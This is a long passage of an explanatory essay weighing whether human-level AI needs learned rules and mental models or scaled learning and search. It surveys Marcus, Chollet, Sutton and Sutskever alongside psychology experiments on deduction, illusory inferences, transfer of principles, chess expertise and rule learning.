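# Can human-level general intelligence be reached by learning principles and mental models, or by scaling game-playing systems?

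## The question, the terms and the argument on each side

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and do the range of intellectual work that people do, including work nobody had prepared it for. Researchers disagree about how to build one. Some hold that people reason with rules, principles and mental models, and that a machine must learn them too. Others trust general methods of learning and search, given far more computation and experience than a person ever gets, and point to the programs that mastered chess and Go.

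A person who hears the rules of a new board game for a few minutes can usually play it passably, and will carry on if the board changes from square to rectangular. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, trained on millions of games. In *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (2021), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis write that it would still need retraining from scratch to play on a rectangular board. They report no experiment on this, and DeepMind designed AlphaGo only to play standard Go.

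### Terms

A rule, such as carrying the one in long addition, is an explicit instruction or regularity that applies to every case of a kind, including cases nobody has seen yet. A principle is a rule that holds across many subjects. One example is the law of large numbers, by which the average of a large sample tends to be closer to the true figure than the average of a small one. A mental model is an internal representation of a situation that a person can inspect and alter to draw conclusions. People use one when they work out in their heads whether a sofa will fit round the bend in a staircase. The closest equivalent in a machine is a world model, the part of an artificial agent that predicts what will follow from an action.

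A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors on examples. The standard method is gradient descent. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. This first stage is called pre-training, and most developers then train the model further to follow instructions and reason. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to get more reward. In chess the reward comes from winning, and for a language model it may come from an automatic check on a proof or a piece of code.

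Test-time reasoning is the computation a system does on a problem after receiving it, such as writing out intermediate steps. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Scaling means improving a system by adding computation, data or parameters without changing its basic method. A narrow system is trained for a single task or family of tasks and needs retraining for another.

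Part of the disagreement over scaling is about how to define and measure general intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, measures it in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* by how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's older definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A program that wins at Go after millions of practice games does well by McCarthy's definition but badly by Chollet's.

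### Three claims that people run together

The case for rules and models usually arrives as one argument. It contains three claims:

- (a) Human reasoning rests on rules and models that people can learn.
- (b) A machine that learned such rules and models would reach human level.
- (c) Scaling deep learning alone will not get there.

Claim (a) could be true and (b) false, because people may also depend on many other things. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave Patel an example in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He had read about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate, solved little puzzles and seemed fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. This is one case, retold from memory, but it illustrates how an agent might keep its ability to reason and still be unable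 to run its own life.

In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words, and systems of this type broke easily. This is evidence against rules that people write by hand, but a machine that learned its own rules might not have the same weakness.

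(a) does not entail (c) either, since a machine may do well by a method that people do not use. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, recalls that a machine using massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. They objected that people do not play that way, which was true, but the machine had still won. Chess is a single task, however, and the dispute is over whether general intelligence can also be reached by a method that people do not use.

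The two routes might also combine, since a scaled network might learn rules that nobody wrote into it. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. According to Transformer, the network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. But in a later experiment, networks that gave almost flawless driving directions for New York had an internal map full of impossible routes. Chollet accepts that a trained network can be seen as a kind of program, but he doubts that training will find the exact program for a task like addition, even where a network of reasonable size could hold it.

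One can also hold (c) without (b). Sutton, for example, thinks that something better will replace language models and that researchers should stop building human concepts into machines.

### The argument against scaling alone

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Data are limited. Language models improve with more text, and the supply of human writing is finite.
2. Trained networks fail on cases unlike those in their training data.
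3. They use experience poorly, and need far more of it than a person to acquire the same skill.
4. More computation, data and parameters will not cure the second and third faults, which come from the method and not from its size.
5. So scaling alone will not produce human-level general intelligence.

The critics spend most of their words on the first three steps, but the fourth carries the conclusion.

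Sutskever told Patel that pre-training will eventually run out of data, and that developers have already moved much of their computation to reinforcement learning. Another possible response to the shortage is synthetic data, which is training material generated by a program. Sonya Huang, an investor, raised this with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Javed answered that people still have to decide which synthetic data are any good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, for example, someone would first have to work out what it needed to practise on. Huang replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had to build each simulator and keep repairing it. The first premise therefore seems well supported for human text, but it is much weaker in mathematics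 and programming, where a computer can check the answers and a model can keep practising without new human writing.

Chollet makes the fullest case for the second premise, describing a trained network as a curve fitted to data. Such a network can handle inputs close to its training data, which Chollet calls local generalisation, whereas people can handle situations quite unlike any in their past. For some months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The trick question in which both weights are one kilo is common on the web, and the model gave the usual answer to that question. Chollet writes that developers corrected such prompts one at a time, and that small changes of wording could bring the errors back.

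Chollet acknowledges that these examples are old and concern models that answered immediately. From 2024, the best systems on his puzzles searched for a solution or adjusted their weights while working on the problem. He saw the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence" in OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at test time. Sutskever's complaint is about newer models, which score well on hard tests but still make basic mistakes. When a user asks for a bug fix, the model may fix the bug but introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. Sutskever suspects that developers, perhaps unintentionally, choose training tasks that resemble the tests, though he is guessing about other companies' practices.

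The critics support the third premise by comparing amounts of practice. The journalist who wrote Transformer's survey needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. This comparison slightly exaggerates the journalist's advantage, because a teenager learning to drive has already spent a childhood seeing and moving, and has perhaps inherited something useful from evolution. Sutskever offers a simpler comparison between two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and the other for 100, and both do very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

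Chollet argues that neural networks learn inefficiently from experience because they lack models and principles. A network learning to land a rocket on the moon by trial and error might need millions of launches, whereas people work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts. The physics took many people centuries of observation to develop, so the difference in experience needed is smaller than it looks, but once somebody has the theory, it replaces an enormous number of trials.

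On the fourth premise, Chollet says that the faults he began describing in 2017 persisted in models four or five orders of magnitude larger because these were still curves fitted by gradient descent. On the other side, Patel argued to Sutton that early models could barely do sums while later ones solve Olympiad problems across many branches of mathematics, which looks like generalisation widening with scale. Transformer found little hard evidence in 2026 that scaling was about to stop working. The premise may be right about a fixed, pre-trained network that answers immediately, but it is much less secure as a forecast about the systems developers now build.

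### Who holds it, and in what form

Marcus and Davis want hybrid systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols. They argue that a person who knows what a sister is can apply the relation to any family, and that a machine needs a way to represent such abstract relations exactly. They would first give it a basic grasp of time, space, causality, objects and people. A few start-ups now work along similar lines. One, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 and says that its system proposed a butterfly-wing structure for a strong, light, flexible sheet. Journalists at Transformer then got a similar proposal from an ordinary language model, so the example is weak evidence that the symbols were needed.

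Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, instead criticises the reliance on scaling large language models (LLMs). "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving the company in 2025. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models that learn from sights and sounds as well as words. These would also be large neural networks. Chollet has changed his position since 2024. He now asks for systems that recombine what they know while they work on a new problem, and he counts test-time search and training as steps towards that.

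Sutskever's version is the mildest. He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow, "just with big computers". He thinks a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything. He later added that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is still adding computing power. In July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later, the Globes report *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's funding at $7 billion and suggested that it might soon show its product.

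### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's short essay of March 2019 is the classic statement of the opposing case. Sutton argues from history that building researchers' own knowledge of a subject into a program helps at first and pleases the researchers, but progress then levels off. A breakthrough eventually comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up search and learning. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for example, some entrants used their knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

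The explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper. Its price hardly changes during one research project, so hand-built knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, methods that can use more computation overtake hand-built knowledge. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

Sutton says in the essay that nobody should build in concepts such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, because their complexity is endless. Marcus and Davis disagree, and would build in some of these from the start. But Sutton doesn't object to a machine that *learns* such concepts. Sutton calls for methods that can discover the structure of the world unaided, so a machine that learned principles this way would meet that demand and could also confirm claim (b).

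The most damaging reply, from Chollet's work, is that the successes Sutton cites all had a fixed task. Once the task is fixed, engineers can improve a program's skill with data or hand-written knowledge without making it more general. Researchers learned little about human intelligence from chess computers. The winning systems also still contain some human design. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same filter at every position in an image, and Marcus and Davis observe that the winning Go system combined several techniques. Sutton could fairly answer that those techniques were mostly forms of search and learning. He told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of research and need not hold for the next 70.

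Many people cite the essay as a reason to scale language models, but Sutton does not. Sutton told Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, when it should learn what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world, so nothing shows whether its output was right. Patel objected that a model trained to solve Olympiad problems does have a goal, and asked why developers could not start from a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton accepted the objection for mathematics, which is closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the physical world behaves. Sutton answered the question by again appealing to history, saying that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake, but that in practice people become attached to it and lose to more scalable methods.

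Patel also raised MuZero, a DeepMind program that needed separate training for every game. Sutton replied that its makers had not been trying to build one agent to play many games, but he conceded that the field has no good automatic method for making what a system learns in one situation carry over well to another. When networks do generalise well, he credits the researchers who adjusted them until they did. This comes close to the critics' second premise, even though Sutton wrote the essay that their opponents quote.

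By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with Javed. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they allowed enormous scaling but then came to depend on a finite stock of human text. Sutton estimated that fluent language is 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. The main complaint was that a model's weights never change once people start using it. The interviewers pointed out that this is a little too strong, since the company Cursor updates its code-completion model from users' behaviour. Javed agreed, but said that such updates pool data from thousands of people and cannot teach one user's copy something specific. Sutton and Javed want agents that form their own abstractions, learn a model of the world in those terms and plan with it. This is close to what the advocates of mental models ask for, provided that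 the machine finds the models itself.

### What would count as evidence

Claim (a) belongs to psychology. It gains support if people who learn a rule in one subject apply it in another without a hint, and if they make the mistakes that a particular mental model predicts. It loses support if people succeed only with familiar content.

Claim (b) has to be tested on a machine. The useful test is whether learned rules or an explicit world model help an agent on tasks its designers could not foresee, after about as much practice as a person gets. Success counts for less if the designers supplied the right concepts beforehand, because they then did part of the learning themselves. Success in one family of games would leave most of the claim untested.

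Claim (c) is the hardest to settle. It would be refuted if even one system reached human level through scaling with its method unchanged, but a failure in any given year cannot establish it. Better evidence would come from testing increasingly large models of the same design on problems absent from their training data, to see whether the gap with human performance shrinks or stays the same. Sutton complained to Patel that nobody really knows what the large models were trained on, which makes a correct answer difficult to interpret.

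The word "alone" is also unclear. Reinforcement learning, test-time reasoning and harnesses have all changed how language models work, and Sutskever finds it ambiguous whether using computation more productively still counts as scaling. A critic can credit every new success to the latest addition, while a supporter can count that addition as more computation. Judging (c) by a success requires knowing what changed between the system that failed and the one that succeeded, and how much of that change was size.

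## How people reason: experiments on rules, mental models and transfer

Claim (a) is that human reasoning rests on rules and models that people can learn. It raises two questions that psychologists have mostly studied separately: how people get from premises to a conclusion, and whether a principle learned in one subject helps them in another.

*Deductive Reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 1999) describes three main schools of thought on how people draw conclusions. One holds that people reason from memory, so that a new problem reminds them of a similar old one. This probably describes much of everyday thinking, but it doesn't explain how someone who knows nothing about atonal music can hear that atonal pieces are nondeterministic and that a certain piece is atonal, and conclude that the piece is nondeterministic. The other two schools explain this ability by formal rules or by mental models. Johnson-Laird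 founded the mental model school, and much of what follows about his rivals' replies comes from his side of the argument.

### Mental logic

Martin Braine and Lance Rips each proposed that people reason with a set of mental logical rules. On this view, a reasoner extracts the logical form of the premises, ignoring what they are about, and applies rules to that form until reaching a conclusion. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which goes from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". It works for any A and B, including ones the reasoner has never encountered. Rips turned his version into a computer program, PSYCOP.

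Harder inferences take several steps. Suppose that if a test is to continue, a turbine must be rotating fast enough, and that it is not. It follows that the test is not to continue, an inference that logicians call modus tollens. Braine and Rips do not give the mind a single rule for it. Their reasoner does the following:

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the test is to continue.
2. Infer by modus ponens that the turbine is rotating fast enough.
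3. Notice that this contradicts the premise that it is not.
4. Reject the supposition, and conclude that the test is not to continue.

Inferences that take more steps should therefore be harder, and people do find modus tollens harder than modus ponens. They also often accept two fallacies, inferring "A" from "B" and "not B" from "not A". *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that, with abstract content, people consistently accept modus ponens most often, then modus tollens, then the two fallacies about equally.

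Braine and his colleagues also asked people to rate the difficulty of a large set of inferences. They used the ratings to estimate how accessible each rule was, and then reproduced the ratings fairly well from those estimates. This was not a severe test, because the estimates came from the same ratings. Johnson-Laird's group got an equally good fit without estimating anything, by counting the mental models that each inference needed. The psychologist Luca Bonatti objected that their theory does not normally work by counting models.

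The subject matter of a problem often affects how people reason about it, which should not happen if they apply formal rules. In 1966 Peter Wason laid out four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked people which cards they had to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Most chose the A alone, or the A and the 2. They should have chosen the A and the 3, because an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. Many more people choose correctly when the rule is a sensible one from everyday life.

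Ruth Byrne found that an extra premise could stop people from making even a modus ponens inference. People told that a man has fish for supper whenever he goes fishing, and that he went fishing, conclude that he had fish. Many stop drawing this conclusion when Byrne adds that if he *catches* some fish he has fish for supper. Braine and Guy Politzer replied that the addition makes people disbelieve the original premise, so they no longer accept a premise that modus ponens needs. Byrne then reported the same effect in cases where people still believed the premise. What people know also matters in mathematics, according to the 2025 paper. One of its problems uses the rule that if two numbers are both even, their sum is even. Anyone who remembers that 3 and 5 make 8 has a reason not to infer from an even sum that both numbers were even.

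### Mental models of a table setting

Johnson-Laird and Byrne propose that people understand premises by building small models of situations in which the premises would be true, and then draw a conclusion from the models. A conclusion is necessary if it holds in all the models and possible if it holds in at least one. Each model takes up working memory, the small store for what a person is currently thinking about, so problems that need more models should be harder.

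Byrne and Johnson-Laird tested this with descriptions of objects on a table, in work that led to a joint paper in 1989. Johnson-Laird (1988), in *Reasoning by rule or model?*, gives the problems and the results. In one of them the jug is to the right of the cup and the plate is to the left of the cup. The knife lies in front of the plate, and the fork in front of the jug. How does the knife lie in relation to the fork? Only one layout fits:

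```
plate   cup   jug
knife         fork
```

The knife is to the left of the fork. Now change one premise, so that the plate is to the left of the *jug* instead of the cup. Nothing then fixes the order of the plate and the cup, and two layouts fit:

```
plate   cup   jug        cup   plate   jug
knife         fork             knife   fork
```

The answer is the same in both layouts, but a reasoner has to build both to be sure of it. The model theory therefore predicts that the two-layout problem is harder.

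A theory of formal rules predicts the opposite. It needs a rule that if the plate is left of the jug, the knife is in front of the plate, and the fork is in front of the jug, then the knife is left of the fork. In the two-layout problem, a premise states that the plate is left of the jug, so the reasoner can apply the rule at once. In the one-layout problem, the reasoner must first work this out from the positions of the plate and the jug relative to the cup, and this extra step should make the one-layout problem harder.

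Eighteen adults each solved four problems of each kind. They were right 70 percent of the time when one layout fitted and 46 percent when two did. In a third kind of problem, two layouts fitted but put the knife on different sides of the fork, so the correct answer was that nothing follows, and they were right only 8 percent of the time. Most of them seem to have built one layout and stopped. In *Schoolchildren’s Spatial Reasoning*, 348 children between eight and twelve solved problems about the positions of pieces of clothing. Those who had pencil and paper drew the layouts without prompting. The children also strongly preferred to consider a single arrangement, even when others mattered, and limited working memory could not fully explain this.

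Rips, a rule theorist, replied that the two-layout problem contains an unnecessary premise, which might distract people, and that the instructions may have encouraged them to form images. Another pair of problems from the 1989 paper somewhat weakens the first objection. Both begin with an unnecessary premise and their remaining premises are identical, so a proof by rules would be the same for each, yet people still did better when only one layout fitted. Walter Schaeken and colleagues later found the same difference in problems about the order of events that had no unnecessary premises. Braine, another rule theorist, conceded that "much reasoning does use mental models".

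Jean-Baptiste van der Henst (2002) gave a better reply in *Mental Model Theory versus the Inference Rule Approach in relational reasoning*, where he argued that a rule theory can include rules for relations that the premises leave open. A reasoner using these rules would also have more work to do on the two-layout problem, so the comparison is evidence against one set of rules, not against rules in general. Johnson-Laird had acknowledged in 1988 that some rule theory might fit his results, since a system of rules can in principle compute anything that a computer can.

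His other experiment from that year is harder to answer in this way. Suppose no artist is related to any beekeeper, and every beekeeper is related to every chemist. It follows that no artist is related to any chemist. If the beekeepers are related to only *some* of the chemists, it follows only that some chemists are unrelated to any of the artists. Formal proofs of the two conclusions take at least fifteen lines and match almost step for step, but the first problem needs one mental model and the second needs several. Eleven adults solved 77 percent of the one-model problems and 23 percent of those that needed several. They also solved 67 percent of the one-model problems containing the word "some", so that word was not the obstacle. The sample is small, though the gap is very large.

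The evidence was mixed. Rips found that an inference from "A and B" was no easier than a matching one from "A or B", although "or" requires more models according to the model theory. Supporters of the theory replied that both inferences were so easy that nearly everybody got them right, and they found the expected difference when people had to produce the conclusion themselves.

### Illusory inferences

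The most striking evidence for mental models comes from a reasoning error. Johnson-Laird assumes that, to save working memory, people represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. *Illusory inferences* (Johnson-Laird and Savary, 1999) recounts how a program he had written to reason this way drew a conclusion that a fuller version of the program rejected. The conclusion seemed so obviously right that he looked for a bug, but there was none.

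One of their problems is about a hand of cards. If there is a king there is an ace, or else if there isn't a king there is an ace. There is a king. What follows?

Nearly everyone answers that there is an ace. People picture a hand with a king and an ace, then a hand with an ace and no king, and find an ace in both. But "or else" means that one of the two conditional statements is true and the other false. "If there is a king there is an ace" is false only if the hand has a king and no ace, and "if there isn't a king there is an ace" is false only if it has neither. Either way, there is no ace. Under looser readings of "if" and "or else", nothing follows, so "there is an ace" is still wrong.

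Johnson-Laird and Savary gave 16 Princeton students two illusions of this type and two control problems that looked equally complicated but could be solved correctly while ignoring falsity. All 16 got both illusions wrong. They scored 88 and 100 percent on the controls. Their confidence was about the same for both types of problem, at 4.4 out of 5 for the illusions and 4.3 for the controls. In an earlier study of similar illusions about probability (Johnson-Laird and Savary, 1996), 88 percent of participants chose an impossible outcome as the more probable one at least once.

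This is a problem for mental logic, because a mind that contains only valid rules should not make the same error every time. Rips suggested that people read "or else" as a programmer might, so that it joins only the two conditions ("if there is a king, or else if there isn't, there is an ace"). On that reading, the popular answer is correct. Johnson-Laird and Savary therefore told visitors to a puzzle website that one clue was true and the other false. Fifteen out of 20 still said there was an ace, though nobody could check who these people were or how they had reached their answers.

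Other critics blamed the illusion on the word "if". Khemlani and Johnson-Laird acknowledge in *Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them* that philosophers and psychologists still dispute its meaning, but the illusion also appears without the word. Forty students were told that only one of two statements was true: that Albert or Betty or both were here, and that Charlie or Betty or both were here. They were also told that Albert and Charlie were definitely not here. Of the students, 85 percent concluded that Betty was here, which would make both statements true. On the control problem, 98 percent answered correctly.

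Bonatti and David O'Brien proposed that people suppose one premise is true, reason correctly from it, and forget the other. Johnson-Laird and Savary reply that the same slip would make people fail some of the control problems, which they in fact solve. That seems a fair answer, although a rule theorist could look for another slip that would not affect the controls. The illusions are also rare. In a computer search through a vast number of possible inferences, ignoring what is false usually caused no error.

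People can also learn to avoid these illusions. In experiments by Yingrui Yang and Johnson-Laird, participants learned to check every conclusion twice, once assuming that only the first premise was true and once assuming that only the second was. They then did as well on the illusions as on the control problems. So a short explicit procedure can correct people's default reasoning, at least on problems of the type they practised.

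### Reasoning as judging probabilities

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think both camps misunderstand what people are trying to do. On their account, "if A then B" means that B is likely given A, rather than stating a logical relation, and people accept a conclusion to the extent that the premises make it probable.

One example is the rule "if it rains, the bus is late", applied to 100 imaginary days. It rains on 50 days, and the bus is late on 45 of them. The bus is also late on 15 of the 50 dry days. If it is raining, the probability that the bus is late is 90 percent (45 out of 50), which corresponds to modus ponens. If the bus is on time, the probability that the day is dry is 87.5 percent (35 out of 40), which corresponds to modus tollens. If the bus is late, the probability of rain is 75 percent (45 out of 60), and if the day is dry, the probability that the bus is on time is 70 percent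 (35 out of 50). These last two inferences are logical fallacies, but they seem reasonable as bets. Ranking the four inferences by probability gives the same order as ranking them by how readily people accept them.

The sizes of these effects fit less well, because people accept modus ponens far more often than modus tollens, while the calculation above makes the two almost equal. Oaksford and Chater suggest that hearing the bus was on time makes people doubt the original statement, which is plausible but adds another adjustable assumption to the theory. Their account of Wason's cards is more impressive. If As and 2s are both rare, as the things people make rules about usually are, then turning over the 2 is more informative than turning over the 3.

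Oaksford and Chater's reading of "if" also suggests a defence of the king and ace answer. A statement about hands without a king gives no information about a hand that has one, so people may disregard it and rely on the other statement. Johnson-Laird and Savary considered a similar defence and objected that a king's presence is no reason to think the other statement is true. In any case, the defence doesn't apply to the problem about Albert and Betty, which contains no "if".

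### Carrying a principle from one subject to another

Schools long taught Latin and geometry because people believed these subjects trained the mind in general. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this belief with simple skills. For example, they had a few people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. People who improved at the practised task seldom improved as much at other tasks, even quite similar ones. Thorndike concluded that practice helps with a new task only to the extent that it shares elements with the practised one.

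People who can apply a principle often fail to notice that it fits a new problem, as Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed in 1980. They used a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10 percent of people find it unaided. Gick and Holyoak first gave people a story about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he divided it and attacked along several roads at once. When told that the story might help, about 75 percent solved the puzzle. Without that hint about 30 percent did, although they had read the story only minutes before.

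In later experiments, published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak gave people two such stories and asked them to describe what the stories had in common. This led more people to solve the puzzle without a hint, and those who stated the shared principle clearly nearly always solved it. These people may have been better at such problems to begin with, but comparing the stories did help overall.

Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) tested whether teaching people the law of large numbers directly improves their everyday reasoning. They gave more than 300 adults problems to which the law applies, such as why a person might be disappointed by a second visit to a restaurant after a superb first meal. Some participants had first read an explanation of the law, some had studied worked examples, some had done both and some neither. About 42 percent of answers used statistical reasoning without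 training, compared with about 55 percent after either the explanation or the examples alone and about 64 percent after both. In another experiment, examples of one type of problem helped people as much with other types as with the same type.

They also telephoned students on an introductory statistics course, ostensibly for a survey about sport, and asked why the best new baseball player of the year usually does worse in his second season. About one in six gave a statistical answer, that an exceptional season is partly luck, near the start of the course, and more than a third did near the end. This is good evidence of unprompted transfer, since nothing about the call suggested a statistics test. But when Fong and Nisbett later delayed the test by two weeks, people did less well on subjects their training examples had not covered, though still better than people without training.

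Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested graduate students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the start of their courses and again two years later. Psychology students improved by about 70 percent on questions about statistics and research methods, including questions about everyday life, and medical students improved by about 25 percent. Law and chemistry students did not improve on these questions. On reasoning with "if" statements, psychology, medical and law students improved by 30 to 40 percent, while chemistry students hardly changed. The students had chosen their own subjects, so this was not a controlled experiment. But general maturation cannot easily explain the results, because it should have helped the chemistry students too.

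Reviews of far transfer, meaning transfer between subjects with little in common, have been much more negative. Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined many studies in which people trained their working memory, learned music or chess, or played video games. After allowing for weak control groups and the tendency of journals to print positive results, they found that the average benefit for general ability was about zero. Like the Latin lessons, this training was meant to strengthen a general capacity through practice at something else. Nisbett's group taught a rule that applied to the test problems, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

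*Spatial reasoning*, a web page by supporters of the mental model theory, cites a possible exception, a 2022 study led by Rob Cortes. In that study, high school students in Virginia who took a course rich in spatial thinking also got better at verbal reasoning, as one would expect if verbal reasoning uses spatial models. But this is one study against many, and the students were not randomly assigned to the course.

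### Chess and stored patterns

Much of what looks like reasoning in experts may be recognition. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognize a great many groups of pieces, rather than having a better memory in general. Simon put the number of groups in the tens of thousands. Each group can also bring to mind a promising move, which would explain how masters see good moves almost at once.

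Only three people took part in that study, and later work has corrected its findings. Gobet and Simon (1996) combined 13 experiments and found that stronger players do remember random positions a little better, probably because a few familiar groups of pieces occur by chance. Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds (1982) asked players to choose a move in positions with randomly placed pieces. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker ones but still chose better moves, so they must also have been better at working out what would happen next. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found that even grandmasters make more serious blunders in rapid games than in slow ones, which would be odd if their skill depended only on recognition. Chess skill therefore seems to need both a large store of patterns, which takes years to build, and a model of the board on which to try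 out moves.

### Learning rules as if writing programs

None of this explains how a person finds a new rule from a few examples. In *The Child as Hacker* (2020), Joshua Rule, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Piantadosi suggest that people store much of their knowledge in something like a programming language, and learn by revising it as a programmer revises code. A small child may add 2 and 5 by counting out both numbers from 1, and later learn to start at 5 and count up 2 more. Both methods give the right answer, but the second is faster. Programmers likewise try to make code fast, simple and easy to reuse as well as correct, and they have many techniques for doing so.

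Any such theory must explain how people search for the right program, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length and nobody could try them one by one. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested one solution against nearly 400 people recruited online in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*.

Each participant played ten rounds, each with a different hidden rule for turning one list of numbers into another. On each of a round's 11 turns, the participant saw a list, typed a prediction and then saw the right answer. All earlier examples stayed on the screen. As in the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, participants had to infer a rule from a handful of cases. One rule turned 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7, and nearly everyone worked it out within three examples. Another rule gave the third, second and first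 numbers of the list, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. About half of the participants never worked it out.

Across 100 rules, people were right 52 percent of the time on average, from 4 percent on the hardest rule to 87 percent on the easiest. At least half of the learners mastered 54 of the rules within eight turns. A random guess would almost never be right, because one wrong number counted as a failure. Even people with no programming experience averaged 49 percent, compared with 53 percent for those with substantial experience. The researchers had excluded 106 people who seemed not to be trying, but a replication with better-motivated participants excluded only one and gave similar results.

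Their computer model, MPL, searches for "metaprograms", which are sequences of operations that build or revise a program. For the doubling rule it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Memorise the examples, so that the first draft of the program is just a list of inputs and outputs.
2. Split each example into its first number and the rest. The output for 1, 3, 9, 7 is then 1, 1 followed by the output for 3, 9, 7, which in turn is 3, 3 followed by the output for 9, 7.
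3. Line up these statements, keep what they have in common and put a variable wherever they differ. The result is that for a list beginning with any number x, the output is x, x followed by the output for the rest.

The finished program works on lists that were not among the examples. In steps 2 and 3, MPL uses the structure of the examples to determine what to change, so it doesn't have to try enormous numbers of alternatives at random.

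With 500,000 search steps per turn, MPL matched typical human performance. So did Fleet, an older system that makes small random changes directly to its programs. With 5,000 steps, Fleet fell far behind, whereas MPL kept at least 84 percent of its success in mastering rules. People took a median of 14.7 seconds to answer, and a quarter of answers took 29.5 seconds or longer. If one idea takes between half a second and a second to consider, 29.5 seconds is enough for only 30 to 60 ideas. MPL remained within the range of human performance with as few as 20 steps per turn. Codex, an early OpenAI language model for writing code, did about as well as people at the 25th percentile, but this result is weak evidence about current models.

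The experiment shows that a learner built this way can be about as quick as a person, but it is weaker evidence that people are built this way. Rule and colleagues chose MPL's operations, and most of the hundred rules suit those operations. MPL often failed when a rule had to be applied repeatedly along the list in a way that it had no operation for. People were right well over half the time on several such rules, including adding up a list, finding its largest number and reversing it. Rule and colleagues expect that people have a larger and more sophisticated set of techniques. They did not test whether learning one rule helps with related tasks, the question Gick and Holyoak had asked.

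### How much of claim (a) survives

The evidence supports a weaker form of the claim. People can find an abstract rule from a few examples, state it and use it on new material, and brief teaching makes them better at this. They also build models of situations, at least for problems about space and time. It is still unclear whether they use formal rules as well, but claim (a) is compatible with either answer.

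The claim that human reasoning *rests* on rules and mental models is too strong. People's background knowledge changes their answers even on problems where logically it should not, and an expert's knowledge includes a huge number of particular patterns that can be learned only through practice. Rule and colleagues themselves say that it is often hard to tell which concepts people hold as rules. Researchers still disagree about the English past tense, where a simple rule covers most verbs and the rest have to be memorized.

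The evidence that people *learn* their rules and models is also narrower than the claim. The experiments on mental models mostly tested adults without special training, and they do not show how those adults came to build models. The ability could be partly innate. The direct evidence for learning comes mainly from the teaching experiments, and even after full training, more than a third of the answers in Fong's study did not use the law of large numbers. A person who has learned a principle must still recognise a new problem as a case of it, and most of Gick and Holyoak's readers needed a hint to do so.

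## Go and chess programs: what scaled self-play learns and where it fails

A strong chess player combines a large store of familiar patterns with a mental model of the board for trying out moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, has a rough counterpart to each. Its neural network evaluates a position without looking ahead, and its search explores the moves that might follow.

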